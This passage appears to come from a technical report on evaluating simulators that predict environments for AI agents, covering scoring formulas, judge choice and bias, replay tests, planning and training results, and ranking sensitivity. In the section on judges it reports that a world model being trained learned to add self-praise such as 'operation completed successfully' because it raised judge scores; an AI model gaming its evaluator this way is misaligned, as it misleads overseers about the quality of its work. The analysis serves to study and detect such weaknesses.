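The published results give mixed evidence about which formula was used. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose Qwen model, scored 18.78 on Search. The second formula can't produce a score below 20 unless some of the marks are zero, so this result favours the first. But the Search rubric includes a zero, so the result doesn't rule out the second.

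The training record of the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model supports the second formula. By the end of training, the model averaged 2.26 for Factuality and 3.10 for Consistency. Under the first formula, its published overall score of 56.39 would mean an average mark of 3.26. Consistency and Format are the two strongest dimensions, so Realism and Quality should be no higher than 3.10, and Format would have to average at least 4.7. The second formula gives an average of 2.82, which easily fits the training marks. This comparison assumes that the team tracked training with the same judge it used for the published score, and on similar cases.

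The choice of formula does not affect the ranking, but it changes what a score means. The top model's 58.71 corresponds to an average mark of 3.35 with the first formula and 2.94 with the second. Anyone adding a model to the published results should run the released scoring program instead of converting the marks by hand, and a new benchmark should publish its formula.

### Choosing the judge

The Qwen team considered Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as judges. It gave each one the history, the latest action and two observations in random order, one from the real environment and one from a world model. The judge had to pick the real one. The team calls this a double-blind Turing test.

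It used the same test to improve the judge's prompts. For each domain, an automated process revised the prompt, checked the errors, and repeated these steps until accuracy was stable. GPT-5.2 had the highest average accuracy and became the judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives no accuracy figures when describing this choice, so the size of GPT-5.2's lead is unclear.

The Turing test and rubric marking require skills that only partly overlap. The team reasons that both depend on noticing fine details, but a judge in the Turing test can use any clue, including a suspiciously tidy process number. When marking with the rubric, the judge has to ignore that clue and compare the prediction with a reference. The Turing test also works poorly for excellent predictions, because the choice between two nearly identical outputs is arbitrary. The team found this when it tried the test as a training reward, and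 dropped the idea.

A more direct approach would be to have people score a few hundred predictions with the rubric, then choose the judge whose scores were closest to theirs. The team does not mention such a comparison in its account of the selection.

The choice of judge affects the level of the scores. GPT-5.2 was the strictest of the three in every domain and Gemini 3 Flash the most lenient, so scores from different judges should not be put in the same table. The instructions on Qwen's model card specify a dated version, gpt-5.2-2025-12-11, which helps keep later results comparable for as long as OpenAI offers that version.

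### What the judges' agreement shows

The team then had all three candidate judges mark the predictions of all 16 models in its results. For each pair of judges, the Spearman correlation between their rankings of the models was between 0.92 and 0.99, where 1 means the same order. The team concluded that the ranking is stable across judges.

These figures are high, but they leave room for large changes at the top. Spearman's formula uses $d_i$, the difference between model $i$'s positions in the two rankings, and $n$, the number of models:

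$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose one judge puts a model first and another puts it seventh. The six models that were second to seventh each move up one place, and the other nine stay where they are. The first model contributes $6^2 = 36$ to the sum and the six others contribute 1 each, for a total of 42:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 42}{16 \times 255} = 1 - \frac{252}{4080} \approx 0.94$$

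At the lowest reported correlation, 0.92, the top model could fall even further, since a drop to eighth place gives 0.918. A drop to third gives 0.991, so even the best agreement between two judges doesn't guarantee that they ranked the same model first.

A correlation over 16 models mostly reflects the easy comparisons. With GPT-5.2 as judge, about 16 points separate the first model from the last, but only four separate the first from the seventh. Judges can therefore agree on which models are weak and still disagree about the order of the top ones. The very small p-values that the team reports don't show agreement at the top, since they only rule out the possibility that the rankings are unrelated. None of this shows that Qwen-AgentWorld did rank lower under another judge.

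The team could settle the question by publishing the full ranking from each judge. Each judge's average difference between the top two models, with an error margin, would be even more useful. Both can be calculated from existing scores.

### When the reference surprises the judge

Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are right, because they may share the same weaknesses. The Qwen team attributes the high correlations to the judge being given the real output as a reference, so it doesn't need to work out what a correct response would look like. This explanation assumes that the judge will accept the reference even when it looks wrong.

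Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested that assumption with 13 judge models and four sets of factual questions. They replaced the correct reference answer with a false one that contradicted what the judge had learned in training, then asked the judge to mark two answers, one matching the new reference and one matching the original. A judge that followed the reference would accept the first and reject the second.

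Many judges failed this simple task. On science questions with a randomly chosen false reference, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance level. The most common error was rejecting answers that matched the reference. In one example, a judge marked "Lando Norris" as incorrect even though the reference was Lando Norris, the racing driver. When the false reference matched the judge's own wrong answer, the drop almost disappeared, so the judges evidently could do the task but relied on their own knowledge over the reference. More detailed instructions did not solve the problem, and larger models were not reliably better.

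Reasoning before answering helped a great deal. On the same science questions, Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but the version that reasons first fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. GPT-5 was the most robust judge in the main comparison and never lost more than 2.8 percentage points.

These results are fairly reassuring about using GPT-5.2, a later model in the same series, as a judge, although Lee and colleagues tested short factual answers, not long terminal outputs. They are also strong evidence against replacing it with a cheap judge. Real environments often do things that would surprise a knowledgeable reader, such as printing a decoding error because a server never started. A judge that scores predictions against what it would have predicted itself could penalise a model for correctly predicting that error and reward one that predicted normal output. It would make this mistake most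 often on the turns that best separate good simulators from poor ones.

In the screen-based domains, the prompts tell the judge to rely on its own reasoning about cause and effect if the reference seems clearly inconsistent with the history. This instruction has a practical reason, since a slow phone or browser can produce a recording of the old screen. But it adds a risk, because it also allows the judge to do what Lee and colleagues warn about.

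A builder can run a similar test on a new benchmark by taking a few hundred cases and changing one important detail in each reference, such as the port number or whether a command succeeded. The original prediction should then lose its high marks, and a copy of it with the same change should keep them.

Judges can also give higher scores for wording that has nothing to do with the reference. During training, the Qwen team's model began adding self-praise such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions, because this raised the scores the judge gave. Adding such praise to a few test cases would show whether a judge used for evaluation has the same weakness.

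### Making the rule-based checks

The Qwen team also made rule-based checks from the AgentWorldBench cases. It first summarised what was known about each trajectory's environment, including its files, running services and tools. It then used these summaries to pick turns where the right result was sufficiently certain, and generated a short checking program for each one. The checks cover three abilities.

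To test controllability, the team added an instruction to the case, such as to make a command fail because of a particular package conflict. The program checks that the prediction follows the instruction and keeps the domain's normal format. In some screen-based cases, the same click should lead to different screens depending on a hidden condition. These checks measure whether a developer can steer the simulator. They don't measure fidelity, because the real environment never ran under the added conditions.

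The error-handling checks use actions that should fail, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist, writing to a read-only location or calling a tool with a malformed argument. The program checks the predicted observation for a suitable error message or exit code. Search has no such checks because its trajectories contain few errors that are certain enough to test.

The checks of long-context consistency use turns that depend on an earlier change, such as reading a file the agent wrote or querying a database it updated. The settings file with the changed port would be a suitable case.

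The team then ran each program on the real observation and on predictions from several models. It kept a case only if the program's verdicts agreed with labels from the rubric judge. It also used a judge model to reject wrong outputs that a program could accept. For example, a check for the words "No such file or directory" would pass a prediction that printed the deleted file's contents and then added those words.

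Filtering for agreement removes badly written programs, but it also makes the rule-based results less independent of the rubric. Suppose the program and the rubric agree on 80 of 100 candidate cases. Dropping the other 20 raises their agreement to 100% without making either one more accurate. The program was probably faulty in some of the 20, but the judge may have been wrong in others, and an independent check would be most useful in those cases.

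*Qwen-AgentWorld* presents the rule-based results as support for its main findings, but some of that support comes from how the team selected the cases. The two measures still differ, since the filter used only some models' predictions and GPT-5.4, not Qwen-AgentWorld, comes first on the rule-based checks. A builder could keep the measures more independent by having a person review each disagreement, discarding the case only if the program was wrong, and publishing how often the judge was wrong.

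## Testing whole simulated interactions and their usefulness

A simulator has to stay accurate for a whole task, and even a low error rate adds up over many turns. Suppose a model predicts each turn correctly with probability 0.95, and errors on different turns are independent. The probability that a 20-turn run is correct throughout is then:

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Almost two-thirds of runs would contain an error. For 90% of 20-turn runs to have no errors, the model would have to predict about 99.5% of turns correctly.

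Real errors are probably not independent, since some tasks are harder to simulate than others. If a model got every turn right in half of its tasks and 90% of turns right in the other half, it would average 95%, but 56% of its 20-turn runs would be free of errors. The calculation also treats all errors alike, although many would not mislead an agent. To find out how often a simulator misleads an agent, a builder has to let an agent use it and check whether the agent's actions would have worked in the real environment.

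### The replay test

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues check this by replaying an agent's simulated actions in the real environment. Their test has four steps:

1. An agent attempts a set of tasks in the real environment, which gives its normal success rate.
2. The same agent attempts the same tasks inside the simulator, where every observation it reads is a prediction.
3. The tester resets the real environment to the start of each task and runs the actions from the simulation in the same order.
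4. The real environment's own success check decides whether those actions completed the task.

The consistency ratio compares the replay with the agent's normal performance:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{success rate on replay}}{\text{success rate in the real environment}}$$

If an agent normally solves 80 of 100 tasks and the actions it chose in simulation solve 60 when replayed, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio near 1 means the agent lost little by working from predictions.

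The test needs no judge model, because the real environment determines whether the agent succeeded. It is also strict, because the agent can't change course during the replay, even if the real environment responds in a way that would have alerted it to a problem. The main drawback is that the tester needs a real environment to run and reset, which the developer of a simulator often lacks.

Replay results can differ sharply from single-turn accuracy. The table shows both for a 7-billion-parameter world model that Li, Wang and colleagues trained, with the ratio averaged over seven agents.

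| Environment | Exact single-turn predictions | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.87% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.60% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.60% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.05% | 0.67 |

The model predicted WebShop more accurately than TextWorld, but its WebShop simulation was much less reliable. Many of its TextWorld errors were probably harmless differences in wording. In WebShop the model had to invent search results, and an agent that buys an invented product fails in the real shop. When the researchers started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1, so the model could evidently simulate how the shop worked once it had the real product listings.

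### Trace2Env on replay

Long and colleagues ran the replay test on Trace2Env and on a language model that they simply prompted to act as the game. They used 100 tasks in ALFWorld and 40 in SciWorld.

| Game | Simulator | Success in the real game | Success in the simulator | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Prompted model | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.91 |
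| SciWorld | Prompted model | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.53 |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.71 |

In ALFWorld, at least 94 of the agent's 97 successes inside the prompted simulator were false. The SciWorld result is much weaker evidence, because the difference between 45% and 60% is only six tasks. In both games the agent succeeded more often in the less faithful simulator, so a high success rate inside a simulator is not evidence that the simulator is accurate.

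Besides its record of the current state, Trace2Env had the advantage of access to 40 recorded ALFWorld games, which show the commands that work. The prompted model had none of these games. With a list of valid commands, it might have done far better than 3%.

### How one false success spreads

A simulated success can be false, as in the ALFWorld game with the unsupported "put" command. The agent had to place two tissue boxes on a coffee table, and by turn 17 it was carrying box 2.

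| Turn | Agent's action | Prompted simulator | Real game on replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Put box 2 on the coffee table | Box 2 is on the table | Nothing happens |
| 19 | Take box 3 from the dresser | The agent picks up box 3 | Nothing happens, because the agent still holds box 2 |
| 21 | Put box 3 on the coffee table | Box 3 is on the table and the task is complete | Nothing happens |

The simulated game remains consistent after the mistake at turn 17. An agent with empty hands can pick up box 3, so the simulator's answer at turn 19 follows from its earlier answer. Neither the agent nor a reader could tell from the simulated text that the game had gone wrong.

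This failure would barely affect the score on a single-turn benchmark, because the benchmark would supply the real history at turn 19. The model would probably lose marks only for the two "put" turns, whereas the replay test counts the whole task as a failure.

When the agent tried "put", Trace2Env correctly reported that nothing happened. The agent checked what it was carrying, tried "put" again with different wording, and then asked for help. The simulator returned a list of commands that included "move", which the agent used to place both boxes. The same actions worked in the real game.

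This case may also explain the 3%. Most ALFWorld tasks end with placing an object somewhere, so a simulator that gets one command wrong could spoil nearly all of them even if it predicts most turns correctly. The errors would then be far from independent, because the same one would recur across tasks. But Long and colleagues describe only this game in detail, so the cause of the other failures is uncertain.

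### Checking that the same tasks succeed

The consistency ratio compares totals, so it can look good even when the agent solves different tasks in the two settings. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, therefore add a pairwise ratio. If $R$ is the set of tasks that the agent solves in the real environment and $W$ is the set that its simulated actions solve on replay, then:

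$$\text{CR} = \frac{|W|}{|R|} \qquad \text{CR}_{\text{pw}} = \frac{|R \cap W|}{|R|}$$

In one WebShop test, the agent Qwen3-8B solved 29 of 200 tasks in the real shop. Its actions from the simulator solved 24, for a respectable consistency ratio of 0.83. But 14 of those 24 were tasks the agent had failed in the real shop. Only 10 were among the original 29, so the pairwise ratio was 0.34.

The ordinary ratio can exceed 1. In one of the ALFWorld tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini solved 7.69% of tasks directly and 9.74% on replay, for a ratio of 1.27. The difference is only a few tasks, so the ratio does not mean that the simulator made the agent 27% better.

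Some mismatch would occur even with a perfect simulator, because an agent that samples its actions may solve different tasks from one run to the next. Huang and colleagues limited this by having the agents always choose their most likely output. A builder who can't do that should run the agent twice in the real environment and use the overlap between the two runs as the baseline.

They also found that an inaccurate simulator overstates the success of weak agents most. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, appeared to solve 85 of 200 TextWorld games in a simulator but actually solved none of them. GPT-5 had no false successes in the same simulator, since it could win every game anyway. The simulator still ranked a larger set of agents in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.85. A developer could therefore use it to guess which of two agents is better, but not to estimate how often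 either one will succeed.

### Checking that the agent makes the same decision

A replay test gives one result per task and doesn't show which prediction caused a failure. Huang and colleagues propose a single-turn test that checks whether the predicted observation would lead the agent to the same next action as the real one. They call this behaviour consistency.

To show why it matters, they altered WebShop observations in two ways. One version removed products that were irrelevant to the agent's task. The other removed the product that the agent needed. They then compared several measures, on scales where 1 is best:

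| Measure | Irrelevant products missing | Needed product missing |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level F1 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Behaviour consistency | 0.76 | 0.10 |

Word overlap again gives the harmful version a higher score. More worryingly, so does the judge model, GPT-4o. It is an old model and compared only the content of the pages, so a newer judge with the agent's task in its prompt might do better. A builder can easily check this by making similar deletions in a few dozen cases.

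The behaviour score uses a second language model as a reference agent. For each prediction, the researchers look up the action that the original agent took next, $a^*$, and calculate how likely the reference agent would be to take it:

$$R = -\left|\,\bar{\ell}(a^* \mid h, \hat{o}) - \bar{\ell}(a^* \mid h, o)\,\right|$$

Here $h$ is the history, $\hat{o}$ is the predicted observation and $o$ is the real one. $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log probability of the action's tokens. Suppose the next action was to click on a particular shirt, and $\bar{\ell}$ is −0.2 after the real page. If the predicted page has the shirt but some wrong prices elsewhere, $\bar{\ell}$ might be −0.3, and $R$ would be −0.1. If the shirt is missing, $\bar{\ell}$ might fall to −2.3, and $R$ would be −2.1. The final score is $e^R$, which is between 0 and 1. It is 0.90 for the first page and 0.12 for the second. The score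 also falls if a prediction makes the right action too obvious, because a simulator that reveals the right action is too easy.

The researchers then trained a WebShop simulator to increase this score. Its exact-match accuracy hardly changed, from 79.05% to 79.19%, but its pairwise ratio rose from 0.34 to 0.48 with Qwen3-8B as the agent and from 0.76 to 0.84 with GPT-4o. The increase for Qwen3-8B amounts to only four tasks. However, the ratio rose in 13 of 16 combinations of game, agent and simulator and stayed the same in the other three, which is fairly good evidence of a real effect.

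The main weakness is that the score depends on the reference agent. The researchers had used Qwen3-8B. When they trained another simulator with Ministral-3-8B as the reference agent, the ratio for Qwen3-8B fell back to 0.34, while the ratio for the larger Qwen3-32B rose to 0.58. The score also covers only one action per turn, so a prediction can pass even if it would mislead an agent trying something else. A builder should probably use two or three reference agents from different families and report behaviour consistency alongside the rubric score.

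### Choosing between plans

Some agents use a simulator to compare plans before acting. Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a 2026 benchmark from an AI developer, tests whether a model would pick the right one. The model gets a short history and five sequences of actions, one of them random. It simulates all five, predicts the reward for each, and the benchmark selects the sequence with the highest prediction. Reka has already run every sequence in the real environment, so it can calculate how much the choice cost:

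$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{r_{\text{best}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}{r_{\text{best}} - r_{\text{random}}}$$

In one example, a robot arm has to press a button. Four of the five sequences actually earn 620, 272, 265 and 211 points, and the random one earns 33. A model that chooses the 620-point sequence has a regret of 0. Choosing the 272-point sequence gives a regret of $(620-272)/(620-33) \approx 0.59$, and choosing the random one gives 1. A model can choose well by luck, so the benchmark separately measures the error in the model's predicted rewards.

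WorldModelGym covers Atari games, robot manipulation and control problems, not terminals or websites. Its plans are also fixed in advance, so it doesn't test whether a simulator stays accurate while an agent reacts to it. But the method would suit a terminal well. A builder could write five command sequences that each try to repair the same broken program, run them once in disposable copies of the machine, and store the results. Testing a new model would then avoid the replay test's main drawback, the need for a live environment.

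Results from WebShop suggest that an imperfect simulator can still be useful for planning. Huang and colleagues let agents simulate several candidate actions at each step and choose the most promising. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 14.5% to 24.0% with an ordinary simulator, and to 25.5% with one trained for behaviour consistency. GPT-4o's rose from 19.0% to 26.0% and 26.5%, respectively. Most of the gain came from having any simulator. With the consistency-trained one, Qwen3-8B solved only three more tasks out of 200 than with the ordinary one, and GPT-4o solved one more.

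Li, Wang and colleagues used their simulator to check purchases in WebShop, where buying something ends the task. The agent simulated each purchase first and went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to ten such checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%, even though the consistency ratio in WebShop averaged only 0.67. Checking one purchase from a real history is much easier than simulating a whole shopping trip, so a simulator may be good enough for the first use but not the second.

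### Training agents in a simulator

The most demanding test of a simulator is to train an agent in it and see whether the agent improves on real tasks. The Qwen team ran several such experiments with reinforcement learning, in which an agent makes many attempts and training reinforces the more successful ones.

Its comparison of two simulators is the most informative. The team took a small number of real sessions from OpenClaw, an open-source platform for general-purpose agents, and expanded them into 4,000 simulated environments. It then trained the same agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with either Qwen-AgentWorld or the general-purpose model Qwen3.6-Plus as the simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives the results on two sets of agent tasks that played no part in the simulator's training:

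| Agent | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Trained with Qwen3.6-Plus as simulator | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Trained with Qwen-AgentWorld as simulator | 69.7 | 55.0 |

Qwen-AgentWorld also scored about eight points higher than Qwen3.6-Plus on AgentWorldBench, so the simulator with the better benchmark score produced the better agent. A fidelity benchmark needs this kind of evidence, but this result comes from only two simulators. They may also differ in ways besides fidelity, such as how well they follow instructions about a simulated environment. Testing more pairs of simulators, including some with closer scores, would show whether the relationship holds.

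In an experiment with software tools, the team trained an agent using Qwen-AgentWorld as the simulator, with and without control instructions that set the simulator's response at each turn, such as an error or a partial result. The results depended heavily on these instructions.

| Agent | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Trained without control instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
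| Trained with control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

Tool Decathlon has 108 tasks, so its three scores correspond to 35, 34 and 39 successes. Without control instructions, the score fell by one task, which doesn't show that the training did harm, but the training didn't help much either. The gain of 12.3 points on MCPMark is more convincing.

Both runs used the same simulator, with the same AgentWorldBench score, but only one produced a clearly better agent. The team's explanation is that the simulator had too little information to respond faithfully without the instructions. That is plausible, since the instructions also described the final state the task required. But because they made the practice harder too, the experiment can't separate the benefit of better information from that of harder tasks.

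In the search experiment, the team deliberately made the simulator differ from a real search engine by telling Qwen-AgentWorld to leave the full answer out of its search snippets, so the agent had to open the pages. On WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks about collecting information from the web, the agent's score rose from 34.0 to 50.3 after 60 training steps. An agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 in the same number of steps. Training in the simulator increased the number of pages the agent opened per task from 2.5 to 4.0. With the live search engine, the number fell to 1.5 because real snippets often contained the answer.

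The less realistic environment gave better training, at least early on. A simulated search engine would lose points on a fidelity benchmark for withholding answers that the real one would have shown. Fidelity matters more when the simulator is meant to predict an agent's behaviour. A builder who wants a simulator for training should also test how well it follows instructions.

### Training the agent itself to predict

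Developers also train agents to predict observations, hoping that agents will choose better actions if they can predict the results. The same model learns to predict and then acts in the real environment, so there is no separate simulator.

The reported gains are large. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that an agent's score rose from 33.3 to 39.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 53.6 to 64.9 on Claw-Eval after prediction training alone. The share of correct predictions in its reasoning also rose, from 69.9% to 78.3%. The RWML method in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* raised a small model's success rate in ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%.

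In September 2026, Che and colleagues tested whether such gains really come from learning about the environment. They compared four versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

- The untrained version served as the baseline.
- The true-observation version earned a reward when its prediction was close enough to the real next observation, as in RWML.
- The mismatched version trained in the same way, but towards real observations that belonged to other actions.
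- For the random-reward version, a virtual coin flip decided each reward, whatever the model predicted.

All three trained versions used the same 20,000 turns from each game and the same number of training steps. The researchers had each version attempt every task 64 times. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@64 is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in 64 attempts. The researchers ran ALFWorld with and without a list of currently valid actions in the prompt.

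| Setting and measure | Untrained | True observations | Mismatched observations | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prediction accuracy | 45.8% | 57.0% | 27.3% | 52.8% |
| ALFWorld with action list, pass@1 | 11.5% | 37.3% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| ALFWorld with action list, pass@64 | 56.2% | 83.9% | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| ALFWorld without list, pass@1 | 0.0% | 9.0% | 14.5% | 14.3% |
| ALFWorld without list, pass@64 | 1.1% | 52.9% | 70.8% | 74.1% |
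| SciWorld, prediction accuracy | 36.7% | 71.7% | 10.1% | 33.9% |
| SciWorld, pass@1 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| SciWorld, pass@64 | 9.5% | 11.5% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

The mismatched version with the action list predicted poorly but kept 89% of the pass@1 gain from training on true observations. Random rewards gave 73% of that gain and the highest pass@64. Without the list, the version that had learned the true observations did worst of the three. The SciWorld results are less informative because every version failed almost all of its attempts.

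The researchers found a similar pattern with another training method, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the answer. In ALFWorld with the action list, pass@1 was 29.3% with true observations and 26.7% with mismatched ones. Random rewards also raised a vision-language model's pass@64 from 34.8% to 39.8% on VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks with screenshots. That is a net gain of ten tasks out of 201, with an error range of one to 19 tasks.

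Much of the improvement seems to come from the agent wasting fewer steps. In ALFWorld with the action list, the untrained agent failed to carry out any action on 63% of its steps, for example because it wrote an invalid command. After training, this fell to between 14% and 20%, and the share of steps the agent spent repeating itself fell from 25% to about 2% or 3%. An agent can learn to issue valid commands and avoid repetition without learning how the objects in its environment work.

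But the rewards did matter. When Che and colleagues kept the rewards from the true-observation training but shuffled them among the model's predictions for each prompt, pass@1 fell from 37.3% to 28.4% and pass@64 fell from 83.9% to 71.5%. This is hard to reconcile with the 87.2% from coin flips, since neither shuffled rewards nor coin flips depend on which prediction was better. Evidently, either the way uninformative rewards are assigned or chance variation between training runs makes a large difference, so gaps of a few points between the conditions are weak evidence.

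The RWML researchers had run their own control, with the opposite result. They trained a model on the same data but rewarded it only for using the right format, and its ALFWorld success rate rose from 13.0% to just 15.1%. They concluded that the rest of their gain came from learning about the environment. But the two controls may not conflict. This kind of training compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Once every answer has the right format, all the rewards are equal and the model stops changing. Rewards set by coin flips stay unequal, so the model keeps changing until training ends. The format control may therefore have been too weak to rule out the general effects of training.

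Better task performance after prediction training is therefore poor evidence that the agent has learned how its environment works. The Qwen team's gains could have the same explanation, since the team compared its trained agent only with the untrained one. But its agent was larger and more capable than a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, and probably had fewer bad habits for training to correct. The audit also stopped after prediction training. In the RWML experiments, agents trained on prediction and then on real tasks reached 87.9% in ALFWorld, compared with 81.0% for agents trained only on real tasks. Prediction training with mismatched observations might not improve the results of later task training as much.

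### Why separate simulators are a different case

The audit doesn't show whether an accurate simulator is better for training an agent than an inaccurate one. Che and colleagues trained models on false observations, but those models then acted in the real game, which responded correctly to every command. An agent training in a separate simulator receives only the simulator's responses. If the simulator lets "put" succeed, training reinforces a command that doesn't work in the real environment, and nothing corrects the mistake until the agent gets there.

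Some evidence suggests that accurate simulators help. Li, Wang and colleagues trained one agent on 1,000 successful SciWorld runs from their simulator, which was highly accurate in this game, and another on 1,000 from the real game. The two agents performed about equally well. Qwen's comparison of two simulators also favours the one with the higher fidelity score. Neither experiment varied accuracy while keeping everything else the same.

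A builder could test this directly by adapting the audit's method. They could take one good simulator, replace a known share of its observations with plausible false ones, such as 5% in one version and 20% in another, and train a copy of the same agent in each. If the agents performed equally well on real tasks, fidelity would matter less for training than benchmark builders assume. The builder should also include an agent trained with random rewards, so that general effects of training aren't counted as a benefit of the simulator.

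## Reading an overall score

Developers comparing simulators usually look first at the overall score. On AgentWorldBench, Qwen-AgentWorld-397B-A17B came first with 58.71 out of 100, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 58.25 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 57.80. The order of these three depends on how the benchmark combines seven quite different domains, and the 0.46-point gap between the first two could be due to chance.

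### How the number is made

The scoring program averages the five marks for each prediction, then averages those results within each domain. The overall score is the plain average of the seven domain scores, so Web's 200 cases count as much as software engineering's 472.

Results from Long and colleagues, who used the released scoring program, settle how it converts the marks. One of their test sets had 45 cases. If each mark is worth 25 points, one mark more or less on one case changes that set's average on a dimension by 25/45, or 0.56 points. If each mark is worth 20 points, the change is 0.44. Their averages on this set include 98.3 and 96.1, which are three and seven steps of 0.56 below 100. No whole number of 0.44-point steps gives either figure. So a mark of 1 becomes 0, a mark of 5 becomes 100, and the full formula is:

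$$S = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7}\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d} 25\,(\bar{m}_{di} - 1)$$

Here $n_d$ is the number of cases in domain $d$, and $\bar{m}_{di}$ is the average of the five marks for case $i$. The smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model's marks during training seemed to support a scale of 20 points per mark, but they probably came from different cases or a different judge.

By this formula, the lead of 0.46 over GPT-5.4 is an average of 0.018 of a mark per dimension, or one extra mark on one of the five dimensions in about every 11 predictions.

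The plain average reproduces the published overall score for every model except the winner, 15 of the 16. The winner's seven domain scores on Qwen's model card average 58.76, which would make its lead 0.52. The team's paper also gives two averages for the screen-based domains that don't match its own table. It lists GPT-5.4 at 60.47 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 60.04, but their individual scores average 60.13 and 60.38. These errors matter little for most purposes, but they are almost as large as some of the gaps between models in the ranking. The calculations below use the individual domain scores.

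### Strengths in different domains

The table shows the four highest-scoring models and the range across all 16.

| Domain | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | All 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 68.24 | 70.10 | 69.90 | 54.93 | 42.96–70.10 |
| Search | 37.82 | 37.26 | 29.30 | 35.14 | 18.78–37.82 |
| Terminal | 57.73 | 53.69 | 57.51 | 59.18 | 41.62–59.18 |
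| Software engineering | 68.49 | 66.29 | 64.55 | 64.10 | 37.44–68.49 |
| Android | 60.20 | 60.00 | 61.74 | 61.50 | 51.88–61.74 |
| Web | 50.98 | 51.80 | 51.42 | 54.66 | 46.53–54.66 |
| Desktop OS | 67.89 | 68.58 | 70.20 | 66.62 | 55.48–70.20 |
| Overall | 58.71 | 58.25 | 57.80 | 56.59 | 42.88–58.71 |

Qwen-AgentWorld has the best score in only two domains, Search and software engineering. It ranks fifth on the three screen-based domains combined, behind both Claude Opus models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The Qwen team attributes this to the other models' training on images, although every model in the test received the screens as text.

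The best Search score is 37.82, and the best MCP score is 70.10. The Qwen team attributes this to web content changing constantly and to facts being hard to keep consistent over a long series of searches. But the Search judge is also stricter about facts, so it is unclear how much of the 32-point gap comes from the task and how much from the marking.

Although the seven domains have equal weight, they don't have equal influence on the ranking. Scores in software engineering span 31 points from worst to best, while scores in Web span only eight. Moving from the worst score to the best therefore raises a model's overall score by 4.4 points in software engineering but only 1.2 in Web.

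One unusual result can also decide a model's rank. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 and scored higher in Search, Terminal and Web, but its MCP score was 15 points lower. If it had matched Opus 4.6 in MCP, its overall score would have been 58.73, almost equal to the winner's. The team doesn't mention this drop when discussing the MCP results. A sudden fall in one domain often has a simple cause, such as a model wrapping its answer in the wrong tags, so a benchmark builder who sees one should read a few dozen of the outputs before publishing the score.

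### Changing the weights

A simple way to test a ranking is to leave out one domain at a time and average the other six.

| Domain left out | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 58.2 | 57.8 |
| MCP | 57.2 | 56.3 | 55.8 |
| Search | 62.3 | 61.7 | **62.6** |
| Terminal | 58.9 | **59.0** | 57.9 |
| Software engineering | 57.1 | 56.9 | 56.7 |
| Android | 58.5 | 58.0 | 57.1 |
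| Web | 60.1 | 59.3 | 58.9 |
| Desktop OS | 57.2 | 56.5 | 55.7 |

Qwen-AgentWorld keeps first place in five of the seven rows. It falls behind GPT-5.4 when Terminal is left out, and behind Claude Opus 4.6 when Search is left out. Its 4.04-point advantage over GPT-5.4 in Terminal adds 0.58 points to its overall lead, which is only 0.52 points. Likewise, its 8.52-point advantage over Opus 4.6 in Search adds 1.22 points to a lead of 0.96.

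A builder could reasonably have drawn the boundaries between this benchmark's domains differently, though they could hardly have left Terminal out. If Terminal and software engineering, which overlap, counted as a single coding domain, Qwen-AgentWorld would score 58.04 and GPT-5.4 57.96, a lead of 0.08. Merging the three screen-based domains instead would widen the lead to 0.90, more than ten times as large as under the first grouping.

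Weighting every case equally also helps Qwen-AgentWorld, because the two domains in which it came first are the two largest. It would then score 57.8, compared with 56.9 for GPT-5.4 and 55.7 for Opus 4.6. Domain size reflects how many trajectories the team collected and how it sampled them, so weighting by size is no better a guide to importance than weighting domains equally.

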